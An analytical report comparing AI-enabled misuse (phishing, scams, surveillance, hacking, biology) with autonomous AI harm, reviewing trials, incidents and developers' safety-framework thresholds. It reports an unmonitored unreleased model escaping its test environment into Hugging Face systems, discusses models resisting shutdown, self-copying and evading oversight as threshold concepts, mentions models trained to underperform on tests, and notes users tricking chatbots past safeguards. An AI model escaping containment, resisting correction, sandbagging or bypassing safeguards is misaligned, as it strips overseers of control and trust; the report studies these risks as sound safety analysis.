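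Some sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots without safeguards, which they said were built for crime. The apparent developers of one such chatbot later admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and that anyone could do as well or better by tricking ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards. By late 2024 such tricks usually stopped working within a week. Forum users also found the open models they could run themselves slow and much less useful. This counts against the argument that small open-weight models are good enough for crime, since these users are the people who should benefit from them. But much of the discussion was about programming, where a small error does more damage than in a flirtatious message.

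### Barriers, bottlenecks and saturation

To explain why adoption was so patchy, Hughes and colleagues use a model from earlier research in which criminals behave like the founders of small technology companies. A new technique has to pass through six stages and can stall at any of them. The table applies the model to websites filled with AI-written text.

| Stage | AI-written websites |
|---|---|
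| Preconditions | Advertisers pay for visitors, and chatbots can write web pages |
| Barriers to entry | Writing hundreds of pages takes too long by hand, but a chatbot does most of it |
| Pathways to scale | People put the text into ready-made templates, such as a directory of local doctors |
| Bottlenecks | Somebody has to edit the pages so that search engines don't rank them too low |
| Weak or absent defenders | Search engines fight back by changing how they rank pages |
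| Saturation | Too many people copy the method, and fewer visitors come because chatbots answer their questions directly |

A better tool makes a big difference only at the stage where criminals are stuck. In hacking, they were seldom stuck on the programming, because they could already buy attacks as a service or copy somebody else's script. Administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out were harder, which fits Herley's argument about money mules.

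Romance scammers also face saturation. One forum user guessed that of 5,000 people who tried to copy a successful AI "influencer", 4,995 would fail. Some scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots, because lonely people could now get romantic conversation directly from an AI.

This is the best evidence that AI has changed ordinary cybercrime less than many people feared, but it has large gaps. Anyone can join these forums, so they are weak evidence about organised gangs or governments. The scam compounds where Gressel's insiders used ChatGPT every day would hardly appear in them. People who find a profitable method may also keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would by now be selling the tools or offering guides. That is reasonable, but they also note that talk of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and suggest this was because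 the methods had started to work. If so, a lack of discussion doesn't always mean that a technique failed.

The team's data also ended before AI agents became much better at hacking. In May 2026 Collier, one of the researchers, told the University of Edinburgh that AI was not bringing cybercriminals real benefits as far as the team could tell, but the data had ended five months earlier.

### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

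Aguirre and colleagues tested whether AI helps less skilled people hack. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. The models were GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most were at or near the frontier when the trial began, but all are now far behind it.

The challenges formed three chains, each a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI seems to have helped them start more than finish. Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of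 those had to follow up three or more times.

This result soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process froze. Both models were publicly available in April 2026 and are now well behind Claude Fable 5.2.

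The retest changed two things at once by using newer models and running them as agents. A novice has to understand and carry out a chatbot's advice, while an agent runs the commands itself and sees the results. The earlier failures may therefore have been due as much to novices' difficulty using advice as to limits in the models' knowledge. The challenges had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, so a real company might be harder to break into.

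The retest shows that AI can now take a beginner through a whole attack, but it doesn't show that modest competence is enough. An agent that completes a long chain of tasks almost by itself is more than modestly competent, however little it costs. Such agents are also becoming easier to get, since open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer think it possible to keep this ability from criminals.

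### Six hundred firewalls

At least one attacker with limited skills has already used AI to break into computers on a large scale. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably after money, who got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control what traffic can enter a network) in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to plan the work and write software. AWS doesn't name the models, but they were older than the best ones of December 2026.

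The attacker left plans, victims' details and the software itself on a publicly accessible server, so the evidence is unusually direct. These files show that the break-ins relied on weak passwords and on firewalls that didn't require a second proof of identity. In several organisations, the attacker then stole every password on the network. But the attacker mostly failed to exploit software flaws, often because the victim had already installed a fix. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. When a target was well protected, the attacker gave up and tried another.

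One would expect a modestly competent attacker to succeed this way, because someone who will accept any victim can skip the difficult ones, which isn't an option for someone who has to get into a particular bank. It is harder to judge how much the AI added. AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, but trying common passwords on exposed devices is an old technique, and the attacker also relied on free hacking tools. Hughes and colleagues would probably say that ready-made scripts could have done much of the work.

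### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Breaking into better-protected systems has seemed to require much stronger models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about 15 hacking tests and puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Newer models, including Claude Mythos 5, have since overtaken it.

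Most of those tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. In Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely use a flaw to run arbitrary code on the target's computer, while Mythos Preview often could.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported was 262% higher than in a typical month of 2025, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used program that AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known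 flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only weak evidence that small models would do well in a real search.

It makes sense that weaker models would be more useful for finding software flaws than for exploiting them. Someone searching for flaws can miss nine out of ten and still benefit from finding the tenth, but an exploit that almost works doesn't give an attacker access to the computer.

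Long attacks are demanding for a similar reason. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from AISI, reports how seven frontier models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on simulated attacks of 7 and 32 steps. A model that got each step right 90% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would complete the shorter attack 48% of the time and the longer one 3% of the time. Bengio and colleagues explained in early 2026 that agents lost track of what they had done, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. A few months later, a new version of Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear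 all cyberattack*.

Weaker models can still be useful for part of an attack if a person does the rest. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models and found only one that could carry out a full intrusion. But its *The Offensive Frontier* argues that models that can do parts of an intrusion already save attackers time and expertise.

### Biology in the laboratory

Laboratory work adds another difficulty, because much of the skill it takes is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with such work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that modelled making a virus. About half had only the internet. The others could also use mid-2025 frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,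 such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the companies' usual misuse filters. Those models are now far behind the frontier.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in the procedures, even though they rarely finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the AI models, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle equipment.

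Models of the same generation made much more difference when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI-assisted novices also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. But the models often scored higher alone, so many of these novices evidently made the results worse, perhaps because they couldn't judge the models' answers.

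*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that AI can fail to supply the necessary knowledge as well as the practical skill. It examines records from one laboratory task in Hong's trial. The task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked, and the models had often given them bad advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

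More people failed because of poor planning (31) than because of their work at the bench, although some of those 31 might have failed at the bench as well. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. Better advice would still not solve the problem that 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

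Some researchers think tacit skill is a weaker barrier than this suggests. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can learn, though making explosives differs from working with living organisms. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that some biological misuse would require only basic laboratory skills, so they regard inexperience as poor protection.

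People who already have the skills may be the greater worry. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five concerning cases of biology research with Claude, all involving scientists, that Anthropic had disclosed. A trained biologist doesn't need AI to supply tacit skill and can judge whether its advice makes sense.

### When modest competence is enough

These successes and failures suggest that modest competence is enough for misuse when attempts take little money or effort, imperfect work is still useful, and the attacker can see what has failed. They also suggest that it is not enough when every step has to work or when the task depends on tacit skill.

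| Misuse | Cost of another attempt | Value of imperfect work | Can the attacker see failures? | Is modest competence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A few cents or less | A mediocre email still fools some people | Yes, from clicks and logins | Yes |
| Romance scams | Low if software writes the messages | Victims forgive many mistakes | Yes, when victims stop replying or paying | Yes for most of the conversation, with people handling the payments |
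| Surveillance | From a fraction of a cent to a few dollars per person | A rough list of suspects is useful to a government that tolerates errors | Often not | Yes for sorting people, but not for reliably identifying them |
| Propaganda | Almost nothing | Most posts only have to look genuine | Yes, from views and shares | Yes for producing it, but not for finding an audience |
| Hacking | Low if any victim will do, high for one particular target | An exploit that almost works is useless, but finding some flaws helps | Usually | Yes against weak passwords, but not against well-protected systems |
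| Biological weapons | High in time and materials | Little, because the steps depend on one another | Sometimes, but often too late | No sign of it: AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks in Hong's trial |

Modest capability is enough only when several conditions hold at once. An attacker can easily retry an exploit and see immediately whether it worked, yet exploiting difficult flaws took a frontier model because an exploit that almost worked was useless. Failures also need to be visible. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that hacking tests suit AI partly because they have a clear end point. Without one, agents struggle to tell an important discovery from one that merely looks interesting.

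Surveillance is a partial exception, because its mistakes often stay hidden but do little harm to a careless or brutal government. The condition should therefore be that failures are visible to the attacker or do him little harm.

Hughes and colleagues did a harmless version of such sorting in their own research. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model far behind the frontier, to search all 97,895 threads for discussions of AI-assisted programming. It took four days, and about 80% of the threads it picked were relevant. But it was almost always wrong when classifying whether people were using AI, debating it or changing how they worked. A police force could use a model like this to choose which posts to read first, but could not rely on it to interpret them.

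The rule also explains why AI can help an existing gang write messages while giving a beginner little useful advice, as in the UK fraud tests. A gang can try a slightly awkward message on a hundred people, but a beginner who follows a bad plan may never contact anyone. But the rule comes from these same cases, so its fit with them is not independent evidence for it.

The answers in the last column will also change as models improve, probably faster for hacking than for biology. A hacking agent can find out within seconds whether a command has worked and, if it hasn't, try something else. In a laboratory, a better model can prevent some mistakes, but it can't speed up cell growth, so the remaining mistakes may still take days to show.

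## Thresholds for misuse and for autonomy compared

Modest competence is most clearly enough for phishing and romance scams, yet the leading AI developers set no capability thresholds for these kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) are safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to classify a new model.

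### What the frameworks cover

| Danger | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No separate threshold |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Exploratory threshold | No threshold |
| Fraud and surveillance | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
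| Speeding up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Escaping human control | Under research | Lower-level threshold | Threshold for systems with sensitive access |

OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

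OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI. Both measure marginal uplift from a fixed baseline, so a model can cross the threshold even if its rivals already offer the same help. The companies consider rivals later, when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more careful than the competitor.

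Anthropic's thresholds commit it to less than they once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

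The companies deal with fraud, surveillance and most propaganda through their rules for customers, which they enforce with refusals and account bans. OpenAI's reports on Cambodian scams and Chinese monitoring tools came from this kind of enforcement. But a ban usually comes after some of the harm, and it doesn't stop anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. A company that relies on such rules also doesn't have to decide, before releasing a model, how much help for fraudsters would be too much.

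### The severity floor

Fraud falls outside OpenAI's framework mainly because the company counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Victims reported about $20 billion in losses from all internet crime to the FBI in 2025, including less than $1 billion in reports that mentioned AI. At that rate, losses from all internet crime would pass $200 billion in ten years, but OpenAI doesn't give a period over which to add them up.

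Severity is one of five criteria that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The right-hand column below applies them to AI-assisted fraud.

| OpenAI's criterion | Does AI-assisted fraud meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path from the ability to severe harm | Only if a great many small losses count together |
| Measurable: tests can track the ability | Largely, since field trials can count clicks and replies |
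| Severe: the harm reaches the floor | Not on the losses reported so far |
| Net new: nobody could do this at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Partly, because the frauds are old but the low cost per attempt is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Unclear, because each victim's loss is sudden but the total grows slowly |

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. There is also a practical argument for leaving out fraud, since small models from 2024 could already write convincing phishing emails. If OpenAI set a threshold at that level, every new model would exceed it, and the company couldn't use the test to decide when to add safeguards or which release to delay.

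The floor is harder to defend for surveillance because it is measured in deaths, grave injuries and money, while the main harm of surveillance is that people lose their freedom or become afraid to speak. Unless imprisonment counts as a grave injury, even a repeat of the mass imprisonment in Xinjiang, carried out with the help of a language model, might fall below it.

Google and Anthropic also set a minimum severity of harm, but neither gives a number. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which is probably an even higher minimum than OpenAI's. In April 2026, Google added a second, lower set of thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe, one of which covers attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has no lower threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, though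 it says it may add more.

### Persuasion and the European code

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk, alongside weapons and hacking, until April 2025. It stopped because it judged that the risks of persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle these risks through its terms of service and by monitoring the use of its models after release. The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations.

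The evidence on influence operations partly supports this decision. An account's existing audience mattered far more than the quality of its posts, so testing how well a model writes would be a poor guide to the damage it could do. The argument is weaker for conversations with chatbots. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots from late 2025 changed more minds than campaign advertisements did, and a company can test how persuasive a chatbot is before releasing it.

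Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because manipulation causes harm slowly enough for society to respond. To test for manipulation, researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assign people to a model explicitly steered towards it, a model without that steering, or no AI, then measure changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

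The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as seriously as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that sign the code must always assess all four dangers if they have a model with systemic risk. The code defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. It gives particular weight to conversations in which people can't tell that someone is influencing them.

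That definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so it could arguably cover a romance-baiting operation that deceives thousands of people in long conversations, or a deepfake call to a finance director. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the code and Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It again defines systemic risk as a risk of severe harm from the company's most advanced models. The code also mostly concerns such models, because the law identifies them by the computing power used to train them. So even the broadest official treatment of manipulation leaves out the small models that a scam gang could run itself.

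### What the autonomy thresholds require

Thresholds for autonomy risk involve four main abilities: completing long tasks, doing AI research, surviving and spreading without permission, and evading correction. In OpenAI's framework, the first means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. That includes deceiving people when the plan requires it, so an autonomous system would need some of the skills that make a model useful to a fraudster. This is a good reason to expect models to reach the threshold for fraud first, because a system that must trick an employee and then complete twenty other steps unaided needs at least as much ability as one that only has to write the deceptive message.

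AI research matters because a model that improves its successors could make every other danger arrive sooner. The companies draw the line in different places:

- OpenAI's Critical level requires fully automated research or a fivefold speed-up. An improvement as large as the one between its models o1 and o3 would have to take a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and the company would have to keep up that pace for several months.
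- Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, meaning two years of progress in one, if automation plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration seems likely. It also counts a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost.
- Google has one threshold for progress that is substantially faster than in the past because of AI, and a higher one for a model that could do the work of any team improving its AI, at about the same cost.

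OpenAI describes the third ability as an AI surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and getting the resources to keep going, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. It treats this and long-range autonomy as research topics, because in 2025 it thought nobody understood the dangers well enough to track them. As well as fraud, its main list therefore leaves out most of what people mean by losing control of AI, though it does include AI research.

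For the fourth ability, Google asks whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Anthropic's version depends as much on a system's position as on its ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge.

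This complicates the second part of the claim, that misuse takes less ability than autonomous harm. If a company lets an agent write the code that trains its next model, the agent doesn't have to steal a password or raise money, because the company has already given it most of what an outsider would have to obtain. A modest model in that position might do more damage than a much more capable one that can only answer questions.

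### How far models had come by late 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons, the most familiar measure of the first ability, describe the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to the top of Cotra's range. Faisal reports that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

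METR had to add longer tasks to get this result, because its old set gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. It also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A human fraudster supplies this kind of judgement himself, but a system pursuing its own aims would have to decide what to do next without anyone checking its decisions.

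ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons projected from models' general test scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI (Google's is in the Gemini 4 model card). At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

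If horizons in real work doubled as fast as those on METR's tasks, a gap of 33 to 41 times would put real work about a year and a half behind. Naam finds that horizons in real work have been growing much more slowly, so the delay could be longer. His figures are probably the better guide for loss of control, because a system trying to escape would face messy conditions. A cyberattack is closer to METR's tasks, since the attacker can usually check whether each step has worked.

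METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

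Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, but the estimate doesn't settle whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, which may not be METR's baseline. The range also includes speed-ups well below twofold. And outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the result suggests that one autonomy threshold is close or has already been crossed. OpenAI's fivefold threshold would still be some way off.

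In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of its test environment and into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This requires about 20% more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing the company's work. The break-in was autonomous harm by any ordinary definition, but it fell far short of loss of control because OpenAI could still pause training and add restrictions.

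The other reason was Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Less than a year and a half earlier, OpenAI had written that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or hacking.

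### Did misuse come first?

The order of events fits the claim. A Russian propaganda site was using GPT-3 in September 2023, and workers in scam compounds were using ChatGPT every day by late 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face came in 2026 and involved a far stronger model.

Time horizons give a rough idea of the distance between these stages. The expert in the German phishing trial needed seven minutes to research and write each email. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had been doubling every 131 days, METR's earlier estimate, frontier models would have reached seven minutes around January 2024. Their horizons reached a working week less than three years later.

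This is only an illustration, because METR's tasks are mostly programming and the early part of the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so models may have crossed that stretch quickly. It is also not known whether a week is long enough for a system to become dangerous by itself. But the illustration does suggest that AI can cross a very large gap in ability in a short time. Somebody who decided in 2024 to deal with fraud first and autonomy later would already have no time left to deal with autonomy.

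METR's definition of a task also helps explain why fraud came early. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among separate people or copies of a model. A phishing campaign is likewise a seven-minute task done thousands of times. A larger campaign requires more copies of the model, but not a model that can complete longer tasks, whereas a system trying to evade its operators has to keep one plan going from start to finish.

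Still, the dates don't prove that autonomy needs more ability, because some of the delay may reflect how people used the models. Criminals could use chatbots as soon as chatbots appeared, but companies have only recently given AI systems accounts, tools and permission to act. Moving the client's money in the first section's bookkeeping example takes fairly little skill, so a weaker model could have done it earlier if somebody had connected it to the bank account.

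The comparison also mixes harms of different sizes. Cheating one pensioner takes less ability than permanently escaping human control. A fair test would compare harms of similar size. Misuse clearly came first among small harms, by two or three years. Neither a criminal using an AI system nor an AI system acting on its own has yet caused a catastrophe, so we can't observe which comes first at that scale.

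The thresholds can be compared by when companies began to worry about them. In 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. In the autumn of 2026 one company's model reached the Critical level for hacking, and another company's research seemed to be moving twice as fast as before. These dates put the thresholds for severe misuse and autonomy perhaps a year or so apart, which is too close to say confidently which comes first.

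For hacking, the two thresholds partly overlap, because either a criminal or Astra itself could use Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems. OpenAI noted in its framework that a model good at both hacking and long-range autonomy might get past the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control every other risk. Better safeguards against criminal customers would not prevent that.

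### Order and size

Even where misuse comes first, it need not be the greater danger. As an invented example, suppose that AI adds $10 billion a year to losses from fraud, and that three years later systems appear with some yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. If that chance is 1% a year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and within four months its total passes the total from fraud. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, the same as from fraud, so its total never catches up. The result depends almost entirely on this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

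The best argument for prioritizing misuse starts from that uncertainty. Fraud already has victims, and people can count at least some of their losses and test whether a remedy works. The frameworks leave the protection of these victims to rules that don't bind anyone with an open-weight model. Some of the remedies would also help later against AI agents acting on their own. A bank that checks unusual transfers properly will stop some of them, whether the instruction came from a swindler, a deceived employee or an AI agent trying to pay for its own computers.

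The case for focusing on autonomy is that societies might get no second attempt after losing control of a powerful system, whereas most can absorb a bad year of fraud and tighten their defences afterwards. The work also has to start before the danger is visible, as OpenAI discovered when an unmonitored model got out. Anthropic acknowledges that a company's argument that its model is safe may at first rest mostly on what the model can't do. That argument gets weaker each time the model improves, so the company needs to have another one ready.

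Banks, police forces, phone companies and email providers already fight fraud, though not always well, whereas hardly anyone outside the AI companies can examine an unreleased model. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that even invited outsiders may not be free to publish what they find. This gives the companies a reason to favour autonomy over misuse when they direct their own effort. The reason is much weaker for a government, which is also responsible for the banks and the police.

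## What evaluators should measure

A test before release is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose a company finds that its new model writes excellent phishing emails. It could withhold the model, but criminals would still have small open-weight models that write adequate ones. Withholding prevents only the harm that criminals would do with the new model beyond what they would do with the best model they can already get. That extra harm is probably very small for phishing emails, but it could be large for fraud by live phone call, where the evidence that small models are good enough is weak.

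### How long a test stays useful

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why one ability after another escapes control. Matching any given level of performance gets cheaper over time, even though training the best model of the day costs more and more. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A rule about the most advanced models can apply to just the few companies able to build them, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people every year.

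Toner therefore proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. The buffer has already run out for phishing emails, but for other abilities companies can lengthen it by delaying wide release, and evaluators can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If a test before release finds a new dangerous ability, defenders may have no longer than that to prepare.

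Results can also go out of date quickly, as those of RAND's hacking trial did within four weeks of publication.

Once an ability has spread, testing for it can no longer guide decisions about releasing a model. Tests can still help banks, police and email providers decide what to defend against, but those tests need to measure different things from the ones used to guide releases.

### The weakest model that is good enough

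Testing only the newest model can't show whether the buffer has run out, so evaluators also need to identify the weakest model that can do the task acceptably. Hackenburg's first persuasion experiment came close to doing this by giving 24 models of very different sizes the same task. Puri recommends testing models directly for abilities such as persuasion and deception instead of inferring danger from computing power.

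The cost depends mainly on how many models the evaluators have to test. If ability rose steadily with size, they could find the weakest adequate model out of 15 in four tests, by starting with a medium-sized model and moving to a smaller or larger one depending on each result. But some small models do much better than their size suggests, so evaluators would need to try several of each size. They could save money by first having software check whether the messages are coherent and on topic, and recruiting people only for the models that pass.

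Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on official tests. Evaluators could reduce this risk by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task before testing it. A criminal could also fine-tune a model this way, and the team that ran the German phishing trial had to do so.

### Cost, labour and bottlenecks

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

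U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio (U) of 1 means that AI made no difference, but the result depends on how performance is measured. In the German trial, the AI's emails got less than half as many clicks per email as the expert's, which gives a U of about 0.4. If performance is measured in clicks per dollar instead, U is about 30. An evaluator who reported only the click rate would conclude that AI had made the attacker worse off.

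*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes that evaluators measure how much a model reduces the time, effort or skill attackers need at the most demanding stages of an attack. To find those stages, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, to examine. Evaluators would combine their measurements into a "cost differential score", much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

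Rodriguez and colleagues also gave 50 hacking challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that is now far behind the best models. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. They also found that evaluators had neglected some promising uses of AI for attackers, such as researching a target and avoiding detection. The method's main weakness is that it relies on estimates of the resources each stage takes without AI, and they admit that these are subjective.

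Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could soon lead to more successful attacks. In fraud, the bottleneck may be recruiting money mules rather than writing messages to victims. If so, testing how well a model recruits mules through fake job offers would reveal more than another test of phishing emails.

Evaluators also need to measure the labour a model saves. In the UK fraud tests, about two thirds of the answers gave a criminal no more information than a basic web search would, but Mai and colleagues didn't measure hours of work. They cite research by Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggesting that tests of ability alone can misjudge the risk because such tests ignore costs, barriers to entry and scale.

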